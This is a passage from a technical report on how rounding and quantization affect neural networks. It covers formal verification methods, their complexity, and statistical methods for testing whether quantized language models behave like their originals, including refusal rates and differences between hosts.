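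The modified network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10. A company that accepts outside models based on a proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic could therefore accept one that an attacker has built to fail.

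Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, for example 0.1 when 0.09999 is enough, does not guarantee that the rounded network meets the specification, because its rounding errors can be much larger than that margin.

### Searching every input of an integer network

An integer network has finitely many inputs, so an exact search is possible in principle. In the earlier two-input network, if x₁ is between 0.75 and 0.80, x₂ is between 0.50 and 0.52, and the program truncates both to six fraction bits, then x₁ can only be 48, 49, 50 or 51 sixty-fourths, and x₂ only 32 or 33. The second term is at least 48 + 4 × 32 = 176 sixty-fourths, or 2.75, and the first term is never negative, so the specification holds for all eight possible inputs.

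An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each can take nine values, there are up to 9^784 possible inputs, far too many to list. Integer linear programming searches them indirectly. A solver receives a list of linear inequalities and looks for whole numbers that satisfy them all. To encode the rounding of v to a whole number y, the list includes

y − v ≤ 0.5 and v − y < 0.5

A ReLU needs an extra variable that is 0 or 1, depending on whether its input is negative. The last inequalities require some wrong class to have the highest score. Any solution the solver finds is therefore a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, the specification holds.

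A method like this is sound, meaning that any property it reports as holding does hold, and complete, meaning that it can confirm every property that holds, given enough time. These guarantees apply to the real program only if the inequalities match its arithmetic. The inequalities above round ties upwards, for example, so they do not describe a program that rounds ties to the even neighbour.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encoded the 8-bit scheme that PyTorch uses. Their tool first computes rough bounds on every neuron, which settles many cases without the solver. It also uses gradients to search for counterexamples. The table shows its results on MNIST test images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. Most of the images missing from a row are probably ones the network misclassified from the start.

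| Network | Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 100 neurons | 4 | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 hidden layer of 100 neurons | 16 | 33% | 57% | 8% |
| 2 hidden layers of 512 neurons | 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 2 hidden layers of 512 neurons | 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 2 hidden layers of 512 neurons | 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

The larger network has about 670,000 weights. For changes of up to 4, checking the smaller network took about one second per image. Checking the larger one took 76 seconds on average and hit the five-minute limit on 15 of 100 images. The solver alone, without the rough bounds and the gradient search, hit that limit on 97 of 100. Running the solver and the bounds on 20 parallel threads improved results by less than 10%.

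Bit-precise solvers are another exact approach. They translate each operation into a logical formula about individual bits, including overflow and cut-off digits, and search for an assignment of bits that violates the specification. This works for any arithmetic that a programmer can describe bit by bit, but the formulas get very large. Henzinger and colleagues made them smaller by fixing values that they could work out in advance, giving each variable only as many bits as it needs, and removing repeated calculations. This made verification up to about a thousand times faster than with earlier tools. Sena and colleagues start from the network's source code and replace curved activation functions with lookup tables. They verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

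### Bounds with a rounding allowance

A method that is sound but not complete needs less computation because it skips the search and bounds how far rounding can move the output. For the two-input network and the same region, the real-number output is at least 0.75 + 4 × 0.50 = 2.75. Truncating each input to six fraction bits lowers it by less than 1/64, which lowers the output by less than 5/64, or 0.078. This guarantees an output of only 2.67, so the method cannot confirm the required 2.7, although the exact search showed that it holds. With eight fraction bits, the output falls by less than 0.02, so it is at least 2.73 and the proof succeeds.

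Murray's certifier applies this idea to FP32 classifiers. Its starting point is the margin, which is the score of the winning class minus the score of another class. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between two inputs. Over the real numbers, an input is robust within a radius ε if, for every other class,

margin − L · ε > 0

With a margin of 0.5, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, for example, the left side is 0.14 and the input passes.

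A rounded program has no useful constant of this kind, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the real-number constant and subtracts two allowances:

computed margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ covers the rounding error in the margin the program computed for the original input, and E₂ covers the error in the margin it would compute for any other input in the region. The example still passes with allowances of 0.02 and 0.03 but fails when both are 0.08.

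The certifier calculates the allowances by applying the error recursion from earlier in the report once per layer. In each step, λ is roughly the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and δ is a worst-case bound on the layer's own rounding error. The bound δ holds for any order of additions, so a server can change its batch size without invalidating the proof, as long as it still computes ordinary sums of products.

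The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify. For the last column, Murray obtained a tighter bound by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference.

| Dataset | Radius | Real-number proof | With FP32 allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
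| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Rounding makes little difference except on CIFAR-10, because the allowance grows with the size of the input. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers each and are large compared with the small radius, so the allowance is about as large as L · ε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and lost only 1.2 points.

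Checking one input took a few milliseconds on a laptop, and the largest one-off calculation took at most a few minutes per network. The widest network had five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 4 million weights. The certifier also rejected every false certificate in Murray's collection, including those from the modified networks.

In FP16, however, Murray's method certified no input on any of the networks. For CIFAR-10, the term nu in the worst-case bound is already 3,072 × 2^-11 = 1.5 in the first layer, so the bound is useless. The √n bounds cannot replace it in a proof about every input, because they hold only with high probability. Chips that keep their running sums at higher precision have smaller rounding errors than this bound assumes, and a bound that accounted for this might work for FP16.

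Murray checked the mathematics with Rocq, a proof checker, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program. Its exact arithmetic has been compared with a verified certifier on three networks, so a bug there is unlikely, though no proof rules one out.

### Checking the code itself

The methods so far analyse a mathematical description of the rounded network, but it is also possible to analyse the code that runs. Engineers already use software verifiers to find bugs in programs such as device drivers, and these tools follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic.

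*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bug that only such an analysis can find. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. In FP32 it returns 0.9375 for x = 15, but 0.93749994 for the slightly larger x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where FP32 numbers are spaced twice as far apart, so it rounds up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381. The denominator therefore grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the result falls.

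They then tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. They knew the right answer for each program because they had either built the program to have that answer or tried every case. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. Most could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving the tools the source code of mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped.

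The wrong verdicts are a more serious problem than the timeouts, which only leave the question open. A tool that is wrong in 3 of every 14 verdicts cannot certify anything by itself. Sena and colleagues had more success with the same general approach, but they simplified the code for each network before calling the solver, while Manino and colleagues ran each tool with the settings its developers had chosen for a competition.

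### Changing the arithmetic to fit the proof

Engineers can remove rounding errors from the program instead of making the proof cover them all. Jia and Rinard describe one way. Suppose every layer input and weight is a multiple of 1/16. The products and their exact sum are then multiples of 1/256. If the program's error in the sum is below 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact sum, whatever the order of the additions. A proof about the exact network then also covers the program.

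Another approach calculates only as many digits as a decision needs. A ReLU, for instance, mostly needs the sign of a sum, which the first few digits usually determine. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) splits each number into a list of 8-bit floating-point pieces, largest first, and stops as soon as the remaining pieces cannot change the result. In one test network with 8.9 million comparisons, a single piece was enough for 92% of them. Exact ties took the most work, and one needed 1,151 pieces.

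The software version is slow, and the chip that should make it fast is still in development. Kushner and colleagues also report that quantization rarely changes the results of the image classifiers they tested, but that when it does, the changes are large and hard to predict.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Two classes from complexity theory describe how difficult verification is in the worst case. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Every NP problem is also in PSPACE, and most researchers believe that PSPACE contains harder ones. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

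Looking for a counterexample in a real-number ReLU network is NP-complete, at least if the specification consists of linear inequalities. Rounding to a few bits does not make it easier, because even very simple weights can encode logic puzzles. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the neuron

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

returns 1 only if all three inputs are 1, which is a logical "and". Similar neurons produce "or" and "not", so a fast general verifier could solve every logic puzzle of this kind.

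Henzinger and colleagues proved that the quantized problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify than real-number ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that the difficulty depends on how the problem is posed. A linear specification compares weighted sums of the inputs or outputs with constants, while a bit-level specification can refer to individual bits, such as the last bit of an output.

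| Network | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the low-precision format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point format specified separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format specified separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

In the first row, a counterexample is short, and running the network once is enough to check it. In the other rows, the problem statement includes the number of bits, which can be very large. Specifying a width of 1,000,000 bits takes only 20 binary digits, but a single input in that format is a million bits long. For bit-level specifications, the shortest counterexample may be far longer than the problem statement, so it may be impossible to check quickly. For linear specifications, Alsmann and colleagues argue that if a counterexample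 exists, a short one does too.

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the richer specifications, but their results show that it requires both a bit-level specification and a separately stated format. An 8-bit or FP32 network has a small, fixed number of bits, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on it.

Integer networks can take much longer to verify in practice than real-valued ones, even when the two problems are in the same complexity class. Over the real numbers, a ReLU consists of two straight lines, and solvers exploit this. In an integer network it becomes a staircase with up to 256 steps for 8 bits, which makes the usual methods very inefficient, as Henzinger and colleagues explain. Huang and colleagues also left more cases undecided for their integer networks than for the original versions.

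### What current proofs cover

The networks in these experiments have at most a few million weights, about a thousand times fewer than a small language model. Murray mentions recent work that applies real-number certification to models with more than a billion weights, but the methods that account for rounding have not been shown to work at that size. In addition, Murray's method fails in the 16-bit formats that language models use.

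Proofs are limited by what developers can specify as well as by network size. Most of them concern a narrow property, such as whether an image's predicted class stays the same when its pixels change slightly. Nobody can write "the answer is truthful" as inequalities on a network's outputs. A developer could specify that a language model's next token stays the same under small changes to its input embeddings, but proving this would not show that the token is a good one. For general behaviour, developers have to rely on statistical tests.

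A proof also covers only the finished network. It cannot show that low-precision training went well, and every retrained version needs a new proof because its weights differ. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described. Kushner and colleagues note that radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in a device's memory, after which the device no longer runs the network that was verified.

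## Testing a rounded model against the original

Such proofs do not yet cover language models, so a tester runs the original and the rounded copy on the same sample of tasks and estimates how much they would differ on all tasks of that kind. With a small sample, the uncertainty in this estimate is often larger than the drop in performance the tester is trying to detect.

### Why "no difference found" is weaker than "equivalent"

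Suppose the original model solves 80 of 100 tasks and a 4-bit copy solves 76 of a different 100. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, because a gap of four tasks often arises by chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 15.5 percentage points to a gain of 7.5, so the copy could be much worse.

The number of tasks needed to detect a real drop follows from a standard formula, which Kotawala (2026) sets out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*:

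n = 7.85 · σ² / δ²

Here δ is the size of the drop and σ² measures how much chance affects the comparison of a single task. The constant 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance (at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size δ). If the two models solve separate tasks with success rates p and q, σ² is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). For a drop from 80% to 79%, σ² is 0.326 and n is about 25,600 tasks per model. A drop from 80% to 75% requires only about 1,100 tasks per model.

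A claim of equivalence needs a different test. The tester first declares a margin, for example 2 points, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the copy is at least 2 points worse and that it is at least 2 points better. Statisticians call this two one-sided tests. The copy passes at 5% significance if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

Three hypothetical results show how the two kinds of test differ. In each, both models answer the same questions, and on 12% of them one model is right and the other is wrong.

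| Questions | Measured change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.0 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.5 | −1.8 to +0.8 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | −0.7 | −1.1 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The first test found no difference only because it was too small to detect one, while the last test found a real difference that falls within the declared margin.

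Published claims rarely meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None had a margin declared in advance, and none was published with the individual answers on the tasks behind it. Five were reported in too little detail for anyone to assess the numbers. The claims may still be true, but readers can't check them.

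### Counting the answers that flip

Running both models on the same tasks removes a large source of noise, because only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails, called flips, affect the difference between their scores.

Suppose that in 1,000 questions, 65 answers go from right to wrong after rounding and 55 go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. By the coin-toss estimate used earlier for pairs of image classifiers, the two counts would typically differ by about √120 ≈ 11 through chance alone. The measured difference of 10 is therefore no evidence of harm. If 90 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the difference would be 60, more than five times the typical size. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

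When both models attempt the same tasks, σ² in the formula is the share of answers that flip, minus δ². The table assumes that 12% of answers flip, the typical rate Singh found in public data on compressed models.

| Drop from 80% | Tasks per model, separate tasks | Tasks, same for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 9,400 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 2,300 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 370 |
| 10 points | 290 | 90 |

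Kotawala found a similar gain in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, where pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The adjustment for pairing is easy to get wrong. For one example that needs 1,028 questions, three of five common formulas and calculators gave 515 after the obvious adjustment, because their unadjusted output accounts for the noise of only one model.

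Flips can be common even when the score hardly changes, because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, the 2024 paper that introduced the measure for compressed models, explains why. A model's chosen answer usually has a larger lead over the alternatives when it is right, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. Flips from right to wrong would otherwise be more common, since most answers start out right and there are more ways to be wrong.

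For example, take a model that answers 70% of four-choice questions correctly. If rounding changes 5% of its right answers, the model loses 3.5 points. If rounding also changes 25% of its wrong answers, and 40% of those become correct, the model gains 3 points. Its score falls by only half a point, although 6.5% of the questions have switched between right and wrong.

Singh made 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, using published answers from models with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. The share of flips, meaning questions that only one of the two models got right, was typically about five times the change in accuracy. Accuracy did not change in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

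The share of answers that flip also determines how many questions an equivalence test needs, however hard the benchmark is. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, a typical compressed model flips 4.8% of answers, and Singh's formula gives 749 questions to certify a margin of 2 points. On MMLU, which is easier and broader, 14% of answers flip and the test needs 2,164 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed on either benchmark.

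These counts are somewhat too low. They are meant to give 80% power when the two models are equally good, but the formula accounts for a chance failure on only one side of the margin. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so its power is about 60%. Reaching 80% takes 39% more questions, or about 3,000 for MMLU. It takes even more if the models differ slightly, because the true difference is then closer to one side of the margin.

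Comparing two compressed copies with each other is even harder. Singh made 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, the GPTQ copy scored 74.28% and the AWQ copy 73.70%, averaged over five such samples. The scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers were right only with GPTQ and 8.5% only with AWQ. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing a different sample of text was enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

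### One model at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits

In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał compared the BF16 original of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, with four smaller versions. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond; IFBench, which measures whether a model follows instructions; and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which the model carries out programming tasks on its own. The 8-bit version did not run on Terminal-Bench.

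| Version | Size | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 55 GB | Matches the developer's figure | Baseline | Matches the developer's figure |
| 8-bit | 29 GB | About the same | About the same | – |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | Slightly lower | About the same | Noticeably lower |
| 1-bit | 6.2 GB | Around chance | – | – |

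The collapse at 1 bit is far too large to be due to chance, and a small test is enough to detect it. At 4 bits, Migdał's tests rule out a large loss but not one of a few points. If the two models' results are treated as separate samples, the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 give an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is about 20 points or more, for example from 70% to 50%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and if only 4.8% of answers flipped, an observed difference of zero would still have a 90% interval of ±2.6 points.

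Another 4-bit version of the same model did worse. *Qwen3.8 27B W4A16 AWQ GPTQ*, the model card from the version's maker, FriendliAI, reports that scores fell from 95.0% to 90.8% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, from 93.3% to 85.0% on AIME 2025, and from 82.0% to 80.8% on 500 easier problems. The card attributes the gap to rounding because both models ran under identical settings. But each AIME score averages four randomly sampled answers per problem, and identical settings do not remove that randomness. With a standard error of about 4 points per score, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 5.7, so the fall of 8.3 points could be partly chance. Still, all three scores fell, so some real loss is more likely than none.

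The two results come from different 4-bit methods and benchmarks, and both are compatible with a loss of a few points, so they don't contradict each other.

Scores also don't measure changes in cost. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that both versions solved, Migdał's 2-bit model took about as many turns as the original but wrote about a quarter more tokens. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, by collectgarbage, reports the same effect in hosted versions of GLM 5.2, which its developer released in 8 bits and other companies serve in 4. The 4-bit services used 6% more tokens per problem, and some answers, which the customer pays for, ran on until they hit the length limit. In one case, two services with the same listed price per token differed by 40% in actual cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developer trained it for 4 bits, behaved much more consistently.

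### The same weights on different hosts

Besides deciding how to round a model, a host chooses the kernels, the cache settings and the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, publishes benchmark scores for each host. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduced its September results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which every host served from the same weights. The results cover GPQA Diamond, which tests knowledge, and TAU-Bench Airline, which tests whether the model uses software tools correctly.

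| Host | GPQA Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the developer | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Novita | 89.3% | 76.0% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |

Most hosts came within a few points of DeepSeek on GPQA but fell 5 to 7 points behind on tool use. Sail Research was about average on tool use but 19 points behind on GPQA, so testing on only one benchmark would have missed some of the failures. The scores don't show the cause of the gaps. Low precision could explain some and software errors others.

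In August 2025, the developer Simon Willison published a chart comparing hosts of the open model gpt-oss-120B on the 30 AIME 2025 problems, with 32 runs per host. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3% (28 problems), while Azure had 80.0% and the lowest host had 36.7% (11 problems).

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

A benchmark question reduces thousands of tokens to a single right-or-wrong result. A tester gets far more information by feeding the same text to both models and comparing their token probabilities at every position. Both models read this fixed text instead of their own output, so a difference in their predictions at one position does not change what they read next.

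Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B — FP8 block + AWQ*, another model card, shows what such a test can resolve. Its maker compared an 8-bit copy with the BF16 original at 142,727 positions in 231 documents. The two had the same most probable token at 96.22% of them. Most disagreements were near-ties, where a swap may not matter:

| How sure the original was | Share of positions where the copy preferred another token |
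|---|---|
| Near-tie | 22.83% |
| Moderately sure | 3.76% |
| Confident | 0.79% |
| Certain | 0.08% |

When an extra step adjusted the weights before rounding, the rounded copy disagreed with the original at 0.79% of the confident positions. Without that step, it disagreed at 1.45%. A benchmark with a few hundred questions could not have distinguished these two versions.

The overall match rate is a poor guide to quality, however. Migdał's smallest 1-bit model scored around chance on GPQA even though, according to the company that made it, its top token matched the original's about 72% of the time. At that rate the two differ once every three or four tokens, and a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

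A better measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the copy gives them 45%, 42% and 13%, the distance is (5 + 2 + 3)/2 = 5 percentage points. Two programs that sample with these probabilities must therefore pick different tokens in at least 5% of draws on average. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study of 19 language models in which the average distance was close to the share of answers that flipped, so a tester may be able to estimate flips without running a full benchmark.

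Many hosts return only text, but the tester can still send the same prompt many times and compare the samples with those from a trusted copy. If the trusted copy gives a token a probability of 50% and the host gives it 45%, about 780 one-token answers from the host are enough to detect the difference, with the same 5% significance and 80% power. For longer answers, the tester can use a permutation test, which measures how different the two sets of samples are. The test then shuffles all the samples into two random groups many times and checks whether the real difference is larger than nearly all of the random ones. collectgarbage found GLM 5.2's hosted versions statistically distinguishable.

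Such a test can be too sensitive. Batch sizes and software versions also change the probabilities, so a large enough sample will distinguish almost any two servers. Comparing the original with itself after a restart, with another batch size or in another inference program measures this noise floor. If 3% of answers flip between two runs of the original and 5% flip after rounding, only the excess of about 2 percentage points is evidence that rounding had an effect. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes research on two models that reports quantization effects as this excess.

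### Rounding at random to see what depends on it

A tester can also find results that are sensitive to rounding without a second model. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) modifies the PyTorch library so that it rounds at random. The tester runs the same program on the same input about ten times or more and checks which digits of the output change. Digits that stay the same don't depend on the rounding, and the rest are noise.

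The tool offers two kinds of random rounding. Stochastic rounding leaves exact results unchanged, so 1 + 1 is always 2. Up-down rounding takes the nearest representable number and moves one spacing up or down with equal probability, even if the result was exact. It is simpler but disturbs the computation more.

Stochastic and up-down rounding also measure slightly different things. When Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues added up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … in FP32, the average of the stochastic runs stayed close to the 64-bit total, while the average of the up-down runs followed the ordinary FP32 total, including its error. Up-down rounding therefore shows how widely results scatter but can miss a bias caused by round-to-nearest. With stochastic rounding, a gap between the average and the ordinary result is a sign of such a bias.

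Older tools of this kind were too slow for large networks. Verrou, the tool used for comparison, slows a network down by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Fuzzy PyTorch was 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou on three networks. One of these was WavLM, a speech model used here to recognize Parkinson's disease from recordings. Its accuracy kept about six significant digits, as many as in ordinary runs, but its class probabilities kept only about four. Because the model chooses the most probable class, errors this small change its decision only when classes are nearly tied.

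Instability inside a network can also be harmless. In FastSurfer, which labels regions in brain scans, some internal values varied greatly between runs, but only in the background outside the brain, which a later step discards. The labels from different runs overlapped by at least 99.85% in every region.

Fuzzy PyTorch runs only on ordinary processors, not GPUs, and support for more number formats is planned, so it can't yet simulate a 4-bit GPU server. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues did not apply random rounding to the exponential and logarithm functions, which gave badly wrong results under it. The largest model they ran had 341 million weights.

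### Confidence, refusals and removed material

Accuracy benchmarks do not measure how confident a model is in its answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which rounding weights to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered the probability that models gave to the correct answer. The drop occurred mostly on questions where the original model was already unsure, and its size varied between models. A program that passes a question to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold would therefore need a new threshold after rounding, even if accuracy had not changed.

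Refusals need separate tests because the failures that matter are rare. If a model complies with none of 300 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Detecting an increase from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 requests per model if the two models are given different requests. An average over a general benchmark would not show such a change.

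Rounding could also undo some of what a model learned late in training. Suppose a developer trains a finished model a little longer, to make it refuse certain requests or to remove dangerous knowledge, and this moves a weight from 0.10 to 0.11. In the NVFP4 block from the start of the report, both values round to 0.125, so the rounded model loses the change. Whether this happens to enough weights to matter depends on the model and the method, and the only way to find out is to test the rounded version. More generally, some behaviours can appear only after quantization, so a safety test of the 16-bit original does not cover the 4-bit copy.

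### A checking procedure

The cheapest checks come first, because they find large errors before money is spent on long benchmark runs. Migdał's runs cost about $3,000 in GPU rental.

1. State the tolerance. The tester writes down a margin for each behaviour that matters and works out the number of tasks before seeing any results. For accuracy within 2 points, with 12% flips, this is about 2,600 questions at 80% power. Harmful compliance needs a much smaller margin, since 2 points there could mean several times as many failures.

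2. Compare intermediate values. The tester runs the same inputs through both models and records how far apart they are after each layer. A sudden jump points to a particular operation, and putting that operation back into high precision shows whether it is the cause. The search does not always end at one culprit. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which tested 8-bit versions of image classifiers, restoring every rounded operation repaired 96% to more than 99% of the flipped answers, but no single type of operation repaired more than 61%. Restoring one type alone can also create new flips, because the scales of the others were chosen for the rounded network.

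3. Compare distributions. This means token probabilities on a fixed set of texts, measured against the noise floor of the original. Counting confident disagreements separately keeps near-ties from hiding them.

4. Run the behavioural tests on the exact system that users will get, with the same weight files, chips, kernels, batch sizes, caches and tool-call code. Both models should attempt the same tasks, and the report should give the flips in each direction next to the change in the score. The scoring program has to stay the same too. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the score on the same outputs went from 23.2% to 56.6%.

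5. Repeat the checks after every software change. A new compiler or sampling routine can bring back an old fault, as in Anthropic's approximate top-k incident. The weights can change as well. The company that made the files in Migdał's tests replaced most of them on August 19, 2026, so those results describe versions that nobody can download any more.
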